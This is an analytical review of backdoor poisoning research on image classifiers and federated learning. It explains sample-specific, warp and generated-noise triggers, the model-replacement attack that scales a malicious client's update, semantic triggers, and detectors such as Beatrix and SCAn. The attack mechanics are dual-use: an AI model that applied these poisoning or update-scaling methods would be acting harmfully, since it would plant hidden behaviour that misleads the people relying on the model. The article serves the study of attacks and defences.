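| Sample-specific noise | 85.5% | 99.5% | 96.5% | 100% |

A network can evidently learn a trigger that differs from image to image about as well as it learns a white square. Poisoning only 2% of the training images gave an attack success rate above 95% on both tasks. The backdoor also withstood pruning much better than BadNets did, and the other defences Li and colleagues tried did not work well against it.

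These results make a less convincing case for hiding the trigger from the developer. The attack uses dirty-label poisoning and gives every poisoned image the same label. On the object task, 10% of the training set is 10,000 images, while the target class has only 500 of its own. A developer looking through that class would find about twenty mislabeled images for every correct one, and could notice the problem just by counting the images in each class. Even at a poisoning rate of 2%, the ratio would be about four to one. Faint noise does little to hide an attack on this scale. The blending attack of Chen and colleagues needed far fewer poisoned images.

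### More distorted than a blended image

Li and colleagues measured how far each attack changes an image with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared change)

The mean squared change is the squared difference between the original and altered values, averaged over all the pixel values in the image. If every value changes by 10, the mean squared change is 100 and the PSNR is 28.1 decibels. If every value changes by 1, the PSNR is 48.1 decibels, so a higher PSNR means a smaller change.

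On the object photographs, the sample-specific noise had a PSNR of 27.2, only slightly better than the BadNets square's 25.6 and much worse than the blended trigger's 45.8. A PSNR of 27.2 corresponds to a typical change of about 11 steps out of 255, and 45.8 to about 1.3 steps. The noise also changed single values by as much as 83 steps, compared with 23 for the blended trigger.

Even so, Li and colleagues judge that their images look natural, while the blended trigger remains "quite obvious, especially when the background is dark". This is compatible with the PSNR results because PSNR, like PASS, averages over the whole image. Their blended trigger was a 20-by-20-pixel white square at a tenth of full strength, in the corner of a 224-by-224-pixel picture, so it left more than 99% of the pixels untouched. Noise that follows the picture's content may be harder to notice even when it changes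 more.

But the only evidence that people wouldn't notice the noise is example pictures and the team's own judgement of them. The typical change, 11 steps, is also much larger than the bit trigger's one to three.

### A trigger made for another image

Li and colleagues also tested whether a trigger works only on the image for which the encoder made it. To each test image, they added the noise made for another image, chosen at random. Attack success dropped from 99.5% to 23.3% on the object photographs, but only from 100% to 98.1% on faces.

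They suggest that the trigger carries over because faces have similar features. They had also aligned and cropped the face photographs, so eyes and mouths would fall in roughly the same places, whereas a dog and a bus have little in common. So how specific a trigger is to its image depends on the data as well as the method. Ma and colleagues describe these triggers as impossible to reuse on another image, but reusing them worked almost every time on faces and 23.3% of the time on objects.

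In an appendix experiment with a different network architecture, Li and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse gave the sample-specific backdoor on faces a higher anomaly index than either BadNets or the blended attack. They still count the result in their favour, because the pattern Neural Cleanse reconstructed looked meaningless. A customer who only wants to know whether the model has a backdoor might not care what the pattern looks like.

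The face result also complicates their explanation of why STRIP fails. STRIP should work when one trigger is effective on many images, as these triggers nearly always were on faces. Yet Li and colleagues report that their attack resisted STRIP on both tasks. This may be partly because blending one picture with another weakens the noise.

The model responds to the trigger in new pictures, even though it has never seen their exact noise, so it must have learned a feature that the encoder leaves in every poisoned image. This feature seems to depend little on what the picture shows. When Li and colleagues ran images of pure random noise through the encoder, the backdoored models gave the target label to at least 99.9% of them. An encoder trained on faces also produced triggers that worked on an object classifier 99.4% of the time, and one trained on objects worked for faces 99.5% of the time.

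"Sample-specific" therefore accurately describes the pixels, but not everything the model learns. In the Android study, Wei and colleagues write that the secret key moves from a fixed pattern to the trigger generator and its string. Both stay the same for every image.

### Bending the picture

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the picture slightly instead of adding a pattern. The attacker places a coarse grid of points over the picture, shifts each point a little in a random direction and interpolates between the points, so that the whole picture stretches smoothly. The same warp is then applied to every poisoned image. At first, the models learned small pixel-level side effects of the warping instead of the warp itself, and Neural Cleanse detected them. Nguyen and Tran therefore added training images with other random warps and their correct labels, so that only the chosen warp would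 activate the backdoor. This requires an attacker who controls the training. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time with a clean accuracy of 94.2%. It also worked on 96% of 50 triggered images that were shown on a screen and photographed with a phone.

WaNet complicates the claim that defences depend on a shared trigger. It applies the same warp to every poisoned image, yet Nguyen and Tran report that STRIP and Neural Cleanse also failed to detect it. They instead attribute the failure to earlier defences assuming that the trigger is a patch. STRIP, for example, blends two pictures, which leaves a patch recognisable but disrupts a warp.

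WaNet could also be called sample-specific, depending on what counts as the trigger. If the trigger is the change in the pixels, both WaNet and the attack by Li and colleagues are sample-specific, because WaNet's warp changes different pixels in different pictures. If it is the rule that produces the change, neither is, since WaNet uses the same warp throughout and Li and colleagues use one encoder and one string. Either way, a defence can fail because the trigger is spread over the whole picture, and not only because it varies.

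### Learning the noise together with the classifier

Li and colleagues train their encoder separately from the classifier it will be used against. *LIRA* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2021) trains the two together. One network generates noise for each picture, within a strict limit on how much any pixel may change. The classifier learns to give the target label to pictures with this noise and correct labels to the rest. Training alternates between updating the generator, to make its noise more effective against the current classifier, and updating the classifier. After a while, it fixes the generator and continues with the classifier alone. The changes to each image are between a thousandth and a two-hundredth of the size of the image's own values, yet the attack succeeded 100% of the time on all four datasets, with clean accuracy about the same as WaNet's.

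Doan and colleagues explain with a short formula why blending would disrupt such a trigger. If g(x) is the noise that the generator makes for picture x, then in general

g(x₁) + g(x₂) ≠ g(x₁ + x₂)

When a defender blends two images, the noise in the blend differs from what the generator would have made for it, so the classifier may not respond.

However, the attacker needs full access to the classifier during training, so someone who only contributes images could use the method of Li and colleagues but not this one. With WaNet and LIRA, as in the case of the malicious cloud company, a faint trigger is mainly useful once the finished model is running.

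### Models inside Android apps

Most of these experiments used models that the researchers had trained themselves. Wei and colleagues wanted to know whether such triggers would also work on models already in use. They collected 38,387 Android apps and found 89 image-related models in 66 of them. Forty of the models classified images, and the team could clearly tell what 11 of these did and what their labels meant. The 11 included models for recognising banknotes, traffic signs, retinal diseases and pneumonia.

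The attacker in this study takes a model out of an app, retrains it on a mixture of clean and poisoned pictures, and puts it back. The attacker cannot access the original training data, so they collect new pictures that match the labels. Wei and colleagues made their triggers with the same kind of encoder that Li and colleagues used, and compared them with DeepPayload, an earlier attack on app models that adds a separate trigger-detecting module to the network.

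| Attack | Average clean accuracy | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | – |
| BadNets | 90.8% | 95.3% |
| Random noise | 91.0% | 95.6% |
| DeepPayload | 87.9% | 83.9% |
| Encoder | 91.2% | 96.4% |

Wei and colleagues emphasise that their hidden triggers had a success rate 12.5 percentage points higher than DeepPayload's, but the gain over a plain white square was only about one point, and the square did better on four of the 11 models. The study shows that hidden triggers work on real models, but their success rate gives an attacker little reason to prefer them, so any advantage would have to come from being harder to notice.

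On that point, the encoder did best by PSNR, scoring 26.4 on ImageNet photographs against 20.9 for the random noise and 15.0 for the white square. Li and colleagues had measured a similar 27.2 for their encoder, but in their comparison a faint square in the corner scored clearly higher. The encoder's rank thus depends a good deal on which triggers it is compared with.

Only the attacker handles the poisoned training images here, so the trigger just has to go unnoticed in the pictures that reach the running app. Wei and colleagues imagine a security camera that mistakes a rifle for a mobile phone when a trigger appears in the scene. But the attacker can alter only the finished picture, as at the front door that Li, Xue and colleagues describe, so the attack is better suited to apps that accept image files. The attacker would also have to get the altered app onto someone's phone. As protection,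 Wei and colleagues recommend making models harder to steal, for instance by encrypting them or their label files.

### Defences that do without a fixed pattern

Defenders responded by looking for what varied triggers have in common inside the model. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), later trigger-synthesis methods such as FeatureRE search the model's internal representations for a backdoor instead of a patch of pixels. The older methods still have trouble with new attacks that vary the trigger; *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) reports that neither Neural Cleanse nor STRIP detected its triggers.

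Ma and colleagues designed their detector, Beatrix, for triggers that vary between images. It assumes that when a backdoor makes a model classify a cat as a truck, the model's internal features still differ from those for a real truck. Beatrix measures how strongly pairs of features occur together, such as one that responds to fur and one that responds to wheels. It flags a picture if these values are too unusual compared with those for clean pictures of the class the model chose. On these varying triggers, it reached an F1 score of 91.1%, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. A high F1 score means that the detector catches most triggered pictures and that most of the pictures it flags are triggered.

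Beatrix did less well in later tests by Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*. It caught 87.9% of the training images poisoned with the method of Li and colleagues on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but only 6.3% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes compared with CIFAR-10's ten.

Yang and colleagues' own detector searches for a direction that poisoned images share in the model's internal representation. For each image labelled "truck", it finds the mixture of clean truck images that comes closest to the image's representation, and subtracts it. In clean images, the remainder mostly reflects details particular to each image, but in poisoned images it tends to include a shift in the same direction, even if the trigger's pixel pattern differs from image to image. On all three datasets, the detector caught at least 99.9% of the images poisoned with the method of Li and colleagues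 and wrongly flagged at most 1.4% of the clean ones. For WaNet, it caught at least 99.6% of the poisoned images.

An older detector, SCAn, also did well in these tests. It checks whether the images in a class form two groups inside the model, and it caught between 95.9% and 99.6% of the sample-specific triggers while flagging almost no clean images. Ma and colleagues had argued that SCAn could not handle such triggers, but they were considering a defender who checks images one by one as they arrive, and they noted that SCAn needs about 50 triggered images to be reliable. A developer who holds the whole poisoned training set has far more than 50.

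Giving every image its own pattern therefore does not reliably protect an attacker from a developer who has the training images and uses recent tools. However, Yang and colleagues assume that the defender controls the training, can inspect every training image and has about 30 trustworthy images per class, and that the attacker uses only one target label. A server in federated learning could not run this check, because it lacks the training images.

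## The case that federated attackers need not hide the trigger

Nor can the server's operator have someone go through the training images looking for white squares. This suggests that an attacker who takes part as a client has no reason to make the trigger faint. The argument runs as follows:

1. Hiding the trigger in training images protects the attacker only from someone who looks at those images.
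2. In federated learning, only the client that holds the images can look at them.
3. A malicious client will not report itself.
4. A crude trigger therefore serves the attacker as well as a hidden one during training.

Even *FTA*, which proposes a hidden trigger for federated attacks, concedes that it is "not necessary to guarantee natural stealthiness of triggers on training data". Its case for a faint trigger concerns what happens once the model is in use, which this argument does not cover.

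The argument assumes that the client holding the poisoned images is the attacker. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), a study of poisoning in real federated systems, distinguishes attackers who break into a device and control its updates from attackers who can only plant bad data on it. In the second case, an honest client trains on the planted data and might find it. A hospital can look through its scans before training, for example, and Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that organisations could remove poisoned data that is far larger than a normal contribution. Someone who slips pictures into the hospital's collection is in much the same position as the insider imagined by Chen and colleagues, and has the same reason to hide the trigger. An attacker who controls the training software on a phone doesn't have that reason, because the software can add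 the trigger to pictures during training and never save them where the owner would see them.

### How one client can replace the model

Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider this more powerful kind of attacker, such as someone whose malware has taken over the learning software on a few phones. They stress that the server "by design has no visibility into how these updates are generated". The attacker can choose the images, change the training procedure, edit the resulting weights before sending them, and change tactics between rounds. The attacker can't change how the server averages the updates or how honest clients train. Someone who poisons a shared dataset usually needs a sizeable part of the data and has no say in the training, whereas this attacker may hold very little of the data but controls all the training on its own device.

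The obvious attack, training on a mixture of clean and poisoned images and sending back the result, works badly because averaging dilutes the attacker's contribution. In the earlier example with ten clients, the attacker's 0.90 moved the average only from 0.50 to 0.54, and honest training in later rounds would soon undo that change.

But the attacker can work out how to cancel the dilution. Let G be the weight's value in the current global model, and L₁ to L₁₀ the values that the ten clients return. If every client has the same number of pictures, the server computes

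new value = G + (1/10) × [(L₁ − G) + (L₂ − G) + … + (L₁₀ − G)]

This is the ordinary average, written as a sum of changes from G. Suppose the attacker is client 10 and has trained a backdoored model in which the weight is X. It wants the new value to be X as well. Putting X on the left and solving for L₁₀ gives

L₁₀ = G + 10 × (X − G) − [(L₁ − G) + … + (L₉ − G)]

The attacker doesn't know the part in square brackets, which is the sum of the other clients' changes. Late in training, however, the model already fits most of what the clients' data have in common. The remaining changes reflect the peculiarities of each client's pictures and largely cancel out, which leaves

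L₁₀ ≈ G + 10 × (X − G)

If a weight in the current global model is G = 0.50 and the attacker wants it to be X = 0.90, the attacker sends 4.50. The average of nine values of 0.50 and one of 4.50 is 0.90. If the attacker does this for every weight, the server's next global model is the attacker's model, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues call the attack model replacement. Early in training, honest participants' changes are large and point in similar directions, so they quickly overwrite a backdoor.

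In the paper's image experiments, the attacker had to multiply its update by 100 instead of ten, because the server averaged ten updates and then moved the global model only a tenth of the way towards the average.

A server can easily detect scaling by comparing the sizes of updates. One client sends 4.50 where the others send something close to 0.50, and the same happens across the whole model, so its update is about ten times as large as it would be without scaling. In the formula from the survey by Li and colleagues, λ₂ expressed how much the attacker cares about someone detecting the poisoned images. A federated attacker may be able to set λ₂ to zero, but then needs another term for the detection of its update.

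Bagdasaryan and colleagues add such a term to the attacker's training and report that the checks they tried did not flag the resulting updates as anomalous. They also argue that a server can't simply reject unusual updates, because federated learning is meant to benefit from clients whose data differ from everyone else's.

### A trigger that is already in the picture

The attacker may not need to alter any pictures. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe a "semantic backdoor", whose trigger is an ordinary feature of the scene, such as the colour of a car. The attacker collects photographs of green cars, labels them "bird" and trains on them. The finished model classifies green cars as birds but still classifies other cars correctly.

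With a semantic backdoor, the attacker doesn't need to hide the trigger when the model is used either, because the trigger is an ordinary feature of an unaltered image, such as a green car. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of a car's vision system that reads a certain advertisement as a stop sign, whereas an attacker using adversarial examples would have to alter hundreds of billboards to get the same effect. They consider a stamped pattern the weaker choice, because anyone able to change an input's pixels could use an adversarial example instead.

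The disadvantage of using a green car as the trigger is that other owners of green cars would set off the backdoor by accident, and some might complain. An attacker who wants sole control can choose a trigger that nobody else has, such as an unusual hat or pair of glasses. This would suit the front door that Li, Xue and colleagues describe much better than their own triggers do.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested three semantic triggers on CIFAR-10, with the server picking ten of 100 clients at random in each round. CIFAR-10 contains 30 pictures of green cars, 21 of cars with racing stripes and 12 of cars in front of vertically striped walls. The attacker trained on all but three of the pictures for each trigger, along with 640 clean images. When the server selected one attacker in one round, the backdoor's success rate immediately rose to almost 100% and then gradually declined, while accuracy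 on other images did not fall. An attacker who used the same pictures without scaling the update failed to plant the backdoor.

They also varied the share of clients the attacker controlled and averaged the results over 100 rounds. With model replacement, an attacker who controlled 1% of the clients did as well as one who controlled 20% and only poisoned their data. The advantage was larger for a model that predicts the next word a person will type, trained on posts by 83,293 Reddit users. The attacker wanted this model to finish a certain sentence with a chosen word, and needed only 0.01% of the users, or about eight, to succeed 50% of the time. According to the results section, data poisoning needed 2.5% of the users, which would be about 2,000, but the introduction gives the number as 400.

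The image results come from a narrow test. For each trigger, Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of the three pictures they had held back. They also kept pictures with the trigger out of the honest clients' data. When honest clients have similar pictures, correctly labelled, the backdoor fades faster. This may explain why the backdoor worked less well with green cars than with striped walls, which look less like the honest clients' pictures.

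A test with a visible pattern is more relevant to whether a crude trigger is good enough. Bagdasaryan and colleagues stamped a pattern of pixels on some of the attacker's images and labelled them "bird". Model replacement planted this backdoor too. Ordinary poisoning left the success rate at 10%, which is what a clean model would score on a test that includes real birds. However, the attacker needed 20,000 clean images to stop the model from calling nearly everything a bird. This is about thirty times what the other clients trained on, and a real phone is unlikely to hold so many labelled pictures.

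*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of federated attacks and defences, reports a similar result without this advantage. Its clients had at most 500 images each. A fixed visible patch, planted through scaled updates in a single round, succeeded 99.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging, but never when the server capped the size of each update. The patch was visible in both cases, so the difference must come from how the server treated the updates.

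### What secure aggregation hides

A scaled update is risky only if the server can see it, and secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing individual updates. In a simplified version of the protocol, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients want to report changes of 0.2, 0.1 and 4.0 to some weight, and the 4.0 comes from the attacker. If the first two clients share the secret number 7, the first adds 7 and the second subtracts it, and the other pairs do the same with their own numbers. The server might then receive 4.2, −1.9 and 2.0, the largest of which comes from an honest client. These add up to 4.3, just as the true changes do, because each secret number is added once and subtracted once. The server can therefore compute the correct average, but it can't work out any one client's true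 change.

The server can still test the new global model, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues go too far when they write that it can't tell whether a round included a malicious model. In the example with ten clients, averaging does shrink the attacker's change from 4.00 back to 0.40, so nothing in the average looks ten times too large. But 0.40 may still stand out late in training, when honest clients' changes nearly cancel out.

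How much this matters depends on how many systems use secure aggregation, and the sources disagree about that. In *Neurotoxin*, which presents an attack, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) write that deployed systems can't use detectors that inspect individual updates because they have secure aggregation. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that more than half of industrial platforms do not use it. Their table of nine such platforms lists it for four. But three of the other five offer related cryptographic methods that can also hide individual updates from the server, and the remaining two are tools for simulating federated learning. The table also doesn't show whether users turn on the methods a platform supports. It is therefore poor evidence that servers can usually see each client's update.

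### Attacks that hide nothing in the image

Most researchers who attack federated learning have not hidden their triggers, as the argument would predict. *Venomancer* (2024), which presents a hidden trigger, says that most existing attacks leave traces in the poisoned images that a person would easily notice. *SAB* (2024), which borrows its trigger from steganography, says much the same. The scarcity of hidden triggers is only weak evidence about what a real attacker would do, because researchers may have stamped a white square on their images out of habit.

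*Neurotoxin* is a better example, because Zhang and colleagues clearly thought about what an attacker in federated learning needs. They add no pattern to the pictures in their image tasks. In one set of tests, they relabel 512 pictures from one class as another, which on CIFAR-10 turns dogs into trucks. In another, they label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, or sevens from a collection of Swedish handwriting as ones. Anyone who saw these pictures with their labels would notice the mistake at once, but only the attacker can see them.

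Zhang and colleagues worry instead that the backdoor will fade, because the attacker may take part in only some rounds and honest clients keep training the model afterwards. They measure a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds its success rate stays at or above 50% after the attacker leaves. With the relabelled classes, their method extended the lifespan from 116 to 279 rounds on CIFAR-10 and from 943 to 1,723 on CIFAR-100. They say backdoors last long on CIFAR-100 because honest clients have fewer pictures of the relabelled class and so correct the error less often.

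These figures probably overstate the attack's strength. Dao and colleagues point out that *Neurotoxin* uses the same images to plant the backdoor and to test it, so the lifespan may measure how long the model keeps misclassifying those 512 pictures, rather than dogs in general, as trucks. The attacker also had one compromised device in each of at least 200 rounds. The server picked ten of 1,000 devices per round, so an attacker would need to control about 100 devices to average one per round. Zhang and colleagues describe their attacker as controlling well under 1% of the devices, but they calculate the attacker's strength from the share of updates it poisons over all of training.

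A crude trigger may also be less effective than a more elaborate one, even if nobody inspects the images. When Dao and colleagues had a tenth of the clients poison their data without scaling their updates, a fixed patch succeeded 58.2% of the time on CIFAR-10. A3FL, which tunes the trigger to the current global model, reached 96.9%, and IBA, which generates a faint trigger for each picture, reached 100%. This weakens the claim that a crude trigger works as well, but it doesn't show that hiding the trigger helps, because A3FL's patch was the same size as the fixed one and its advantage came from the tuning. Dao and colleagues suggest that the tuned triggers resemble natural features of the target class. These triggers succeeded up to 60% of the time before the attackers had poisoned anything, so they are partly adversarial examples.

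### Models that someone else has trained

The argument applies whenever the defender never sees the training images, even if there aren't many clients or a server that averages their updates. It therefore also applies to a person who downloads a finished model and to a hospital or school that pays an outside company to train one. *SAB* considers the latter case alongside federated learning.

A malicious company that trains a model for a customer is in a stronger position than a federated attacker. It doesn't share the model with honest clients whose updates would dilute the backdoor, so it doesn't need to send a suspiciously large update. Later honest training won't weaken the backdoor either, unless the customer retrains the model. The customer can still search the finished weights for a backdoor, as Wang and colleagues do in *Neural Cleanse*, and that method found faint triggers as well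 as white squares.

Li, Xue and colleagues nevertheless hid their triggers from such a customer, mainly because somebody might look at the inputs. *FTA* gives the same reason for hiding triggers in federated learning.

### How many devices an attacker can control

All of this assumes that the attacker can control enough clients in the federation. According to *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), research papers commonly assume only that honest clients are in the majority, so the attacker may control almost half of them. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023) notes that some attacks also need compromised clients to take part continuously.

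Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, drew on the literature and discussions with experts to estimate what share of clients an attacker could realistically control in a large system of phones. They put the limit at about 0.01% for an attacker who breaks into devices and alters their updates, and 0.1% for one who only plants bad data. Google's keyboard app, which uses federated learning to predict words, has about a billion installations, so these limits would amount to about 100,000 and 1 million phones.

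| Attacker | Share of clients | Same share of a billion phones |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic limit for altering updates (Shejwalkar and colleagues) | 0.01% | 100,000 |
| Realistic limit for planting data (Shejwalkar and colleagues) | 0.1% | 1 million |
| Word prediction (Bagdasaryan and colleagues) | 0.01% | 100,000 |
| Semantic triggers in images (Bagdasaryan and colleagues) | 1% | 10 million |
| *BackFed* benchmark (Dao and colleagues) | 10% | 100 million |

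Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a cheap phone at about $25, so 100,000 phones would cost about $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to break into the phones' software, avoid Google's checks and keep up with changes to the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues remark that a team able to do all this could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider at an app company might reach a much larger share of phones, but could probably take over the server as well.

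A federation of hospitals or banks, by contrast, may have only a handful of members, so a single malicious one would make up a large share. But Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it unlikely that anyone could control a member long enough to mount an attack, since these organisations have contracts with one another and professionals who maintain their systems.

They conclude that federated learning is "highly robust in practice", even with simple defences that need little computation. But their experiments cover only untargeted poisoning, which aims to make the model worse at everything. Zhang and colleagues object that these results are weak evidence about backdoors. The objection is fair, because an untargeted attacker has to counteract the updates from all the honest clients, whereas a backdoor concerns inputs that honest clients may rarely or never have. The word-prediction attack by Bagdasaryan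 and colleagues worked with 0.01% of the clients, which is within the realistic limit, although they tested it on a server that simply averaged the updates.

The limit on how many clients an attacker controls also affects which attacks are possible. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server picks 100 per round, only about one round in a hundred will include a malicious client. An attacker who needs a single round can wait for it, particularly if the system keeps training for as long as people use it. An attacker who needs several clients at once, or many rounds in a row, has little chance. Chen, Zhao and their co-authors calculate that an attacker would have to control at least 71 of 100 clients to be 99% sure of having four among the ten in a round. An attacker with few devices therefore needs each update to have a large effect, which pushes it towards scaling its updates and makes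 them more conspicuous.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues also reran a range of attacks, including backdoors, under more realistic conditions, with clients that differ in their data, computing power and connections. They found that idealised tests often overstate the danger. Several attacks that had looked consistently strong became unreliable or noticeably reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about systems in which organisations hold different information about the same people.

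How honest clients train also strongly affects how long a backdoor lasts. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, noticed that in the original test of A3FL, the honest clients' learning rate fell sharply just as the attack began. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, so the honest clients became less able to overwrite the backdoor. With a constant rate, the backdoor's lifespan was up to 79% shorter, though clean accuracy also fell. By choosing the honest clients' settings more carefully, and without inspecting any images or updates, Lachnit and Karame shortened the lifespan by as much as 98.6%, while clean accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points.

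## The case that a hidden trigger still helps in federated learning

In *FTA*, Yanqi Qiao and four colleagues at Delft University of Technology make the fullest case for hidden triggers. They accept the argument about training images, but give two other reasons to make the trigger faint. First, a person may look at the triggered picture once the model is in use. Second, a conspicuous trigger may change the model in ways that reveal the attacker to the server, even if nobody looks at a picture.

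First, a hidden trigger can make an attack look like an ordinary mistake. If a model labels an ordinary-looking picture of a cat as a truck, the user will probably blame the model, but if the picture has a white square in the corner, the user may suspect that somebody caused the mistake on purpose. Qiao and colleagues assume that users or evaluators will look at the pictures and notice the difference, but offer no evidence about how often this happens.

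### A new feature and a new route

The second reason is about what the model has to learn. The early layers of a classifier compute features, such as how strongly a picture suggests wheels or fur. Qiao and colleagues use the term "route" for the path from these features to a class's score.

Consider a toy model with two features and two classes:

truck score = 3 × wheels

cat score = 3 × fur

An ordinary cat picture might have a value of 0 for wheels and 1 for fur, so its truck score is 0 and its cat score is 3. The attacker wants the model to classify cat pictures that contain the trigger as trucks.

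Suppose the first trigger is a pattern that the model partly mistakes for wheels. Adding this trigger to the cat raises wheels to 0.7 and lowers fur to 0.8. The truck score is now 2.1 and the cat score 2.4, so the model still narrowly answers "cat". Raising the weight between wheels and the truck score from 3 to 3.5 increases the truck score to 2.45, and the answer becomes "truck".

The second trigger is a white square. Neither feature responds to it, so the scores stay at 0 and 3. Training first has to create a new feature by changing the early layers until some neuron responds to the square, for example with an output of 1 when the square is present and 0 otherwise. Training then has to create a new route by raising the weight between that neuron and the truck score from 0 to above 3, say 3.5.

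The white square therefore needs a change of 3.5 in the last layer instead of 0.5, plus the changes to the early layers. Honest clients have no white squares in their pictures, so they have no reason to make any of these changes. The attacker's update is likely to be larger than theirs and to point in a different direction.

Qiao and colleagues expect the route to leave its clearest traces in the fully connected layers, where every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer. By their description of their smaller network, the two fully connected layers together hold 98% of the weights, but the last one holds only 1,290 of about 1.2 million, or 0.1%. They mistakenly give the 98% figure for the last layer alone. The traces in that layer could therefore be a tiny part of the update, although a server could still find them by examining the layer separately.

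*SPA* (2025), which presents another federated attack, makes a similar argument. A model tends to learn a fixed trigger as a separate task, which makes the model look abnormal. But this separation makes it easier for the model to link the trigger to the target label.

### A generator that follows the global model

Qiao and colleagues want a trigger like the first one in the example. They use a small neural network, the generator, to compute faint noise for each picture:

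poisoned image = x + g(x), with ‖g(x)‖₂ ≤ ε

Here x is the clean picture, g(x) is the noise and ε is the limit on the noise's L2 norm. *LIRA* also generates noise for each picture, but its attacker controls the whole training process. A federated attacker has to work with a global model that other clients keep changing.

When the server selects the malicious client, the client first freezes the global model and trains the generator until its noise makes the model give the target label. It then freezes the generator and trains the model on clean and poisoned images. The next time the server selects it, the client continues training the generator on the new global model, whose features may have shifted. If the attacker controls several clients, they pool some of their data so that their generators produce the same triggers.

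The generator's training rewards only the target label and doesn't directly reward features that resemble the target class. Because the model's weights stay fixed during this step, the generator can succeed only by producing features that the model already associates with that label. At this point the triggered picture is an adversarial example, and the client then trains the model to respond to it more reliably.

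### Results with one attacker in a thousand clients

The experiments used CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet (small colour photographs in 200 classes), Fashion-MNIST (grey pictures of clothing) and FEMNIST (handwritten characters). Only about 0.1% of clients were malicious (one to three out of 1,000 to 3,000), but the attacker supplied one of the ten updates in every round it attacked. With random selection, a single attacker among 1,000 clients would be chosen about once in 100 rounds. In some tests the attacker submitted up to 100 updates, which would take about 10,000 rounds at that rate.

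Under these conditions, Qiao and colleagues report attack success rates above 98%. The attack also worked faster than its rivals, reaching nearly 83% on CIFAR-10 after 50 rounds, about 60 percentage points above the others' average. It continued to work against the defences the researchers tried.

They also compared its effect on clean accuracy with that of a white square:

| Dataset | No attack | White square | FTA |
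|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.2% | 85.1% | 90.0% |
| FEMNIST | 92.1% | 91.3% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.7% | 56.3% | 60.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 25.2% | 19.1% | 25.1% |

FTA lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 points, while the white square lowered it by five or six points on three of the datasets. This fits the argument that a white square changes the model more. But on those three datasets the attack began at the start of training, and the models still performed poorly when it ended, especially on Tiny ImageNet. On FEMNIST, where the attacker waited until the model had largely finished learning, the square lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. Much of the damage may therefore come from attacking early, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already found to be a bad idea.

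Qiao and colleagues provided more direct evidence by plotting the model's internal representations of images as points on a plane. Images with a white square formed a separate cluster, whereas images with FTA's noise overlapped with real members of the target class. FTA's malicious updates were also more similar to honest updates than those from the white-square attack.

FTA's backdoor lasted longer than the ordinary white-square attack's, but not as long as *Neurotoxin*'s. On Fashion-MNIST, 500 rounds into a test and long after the attacker had left, FTA still succeeded 73% of the time, compared with about 12% for the white-square attack and 82% for *Neurotoxin*. Qiao and colleagues also used a visible square as *Neurotoxin*'s trigger, so a visible trigger can outlast a hidden one if the attacker chooses carefully which weights to change.

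They found two limits. Making the noise smaller reduced the attack's success, eventually to nearly zero on CIFAR-10, FEMNIST and Tiny ImageNet. And people can still easily see the noise on the grey pictures of Fashion-MNIST and FEMNIST, even though a standard similarity score rates the triggered Fashion-MNIST pictures at 0.997 out of 1. So on half of the datasets, the trigger doesn't serve the first reason for hiding it.

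### IBA and Venomancer

Two other attacks combine federated learning with faint, generated noise. In *IBA* (2023), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues want a trigger that can "evade both human and machine inspections", though they don't specify who in a federation would do the human inspection. They also want the backdoor to last after the attacker leaves.

The generator limits how much any pixel can change. The limit starts loose, because more obvious triggers are easier to learn, and gradually tightens. With one malicious client taking part in every tenth round, the attack succeeded 87.1% of the time on CIFAR-10, 94.2% on Tiny ImageNet and 99.1% on handwritten digits. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.6 points.

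Nguyen and colleagues compared how long IBA lasts with how long an attack that splits a visible pattern among several clients does. On CIFAR-10, 250 rounds after the attackers left, IBA's success rate had fallen only from 87.5% to 83.2%, while the visible pattern's had fallen from 69.6% to 42.6%. But in this test IBA, unlike the other attack, changed only weights that honest clients rarely update, as *Neurotoxin* does. The generated noise may also have fooled the model without any backdoor, as it sometimes did in the tests by Dao and colleagues, and in those cases honest training has no backdoor to erase.

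*Venomancer* likewise hides its trigger from people who might inspect the poisoned images. It lets the attacker choose the target label when using the backdoor, so the model can be made to classify the same image of a cat as a truck or a frog. Two of the 100 clients were malicious, but they supplied two of the ten updates in every round. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time on Fashion-MNIST and more than 95% of the time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits.

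Son Nguyen and colleagues, who designed *Venomancer*, report that limiting the size of the noise does not work well in federated learning. With a loose limit, the attack did almost as well as *Venomancer*, but people could see the noise. With a limit tight enough to match *Venomancer*'s images, the success rate fell to between 40% and 50%. They therefore penalise visible differences during training instead of imposing a strict limit, so the generator can put more noise where it matters most.

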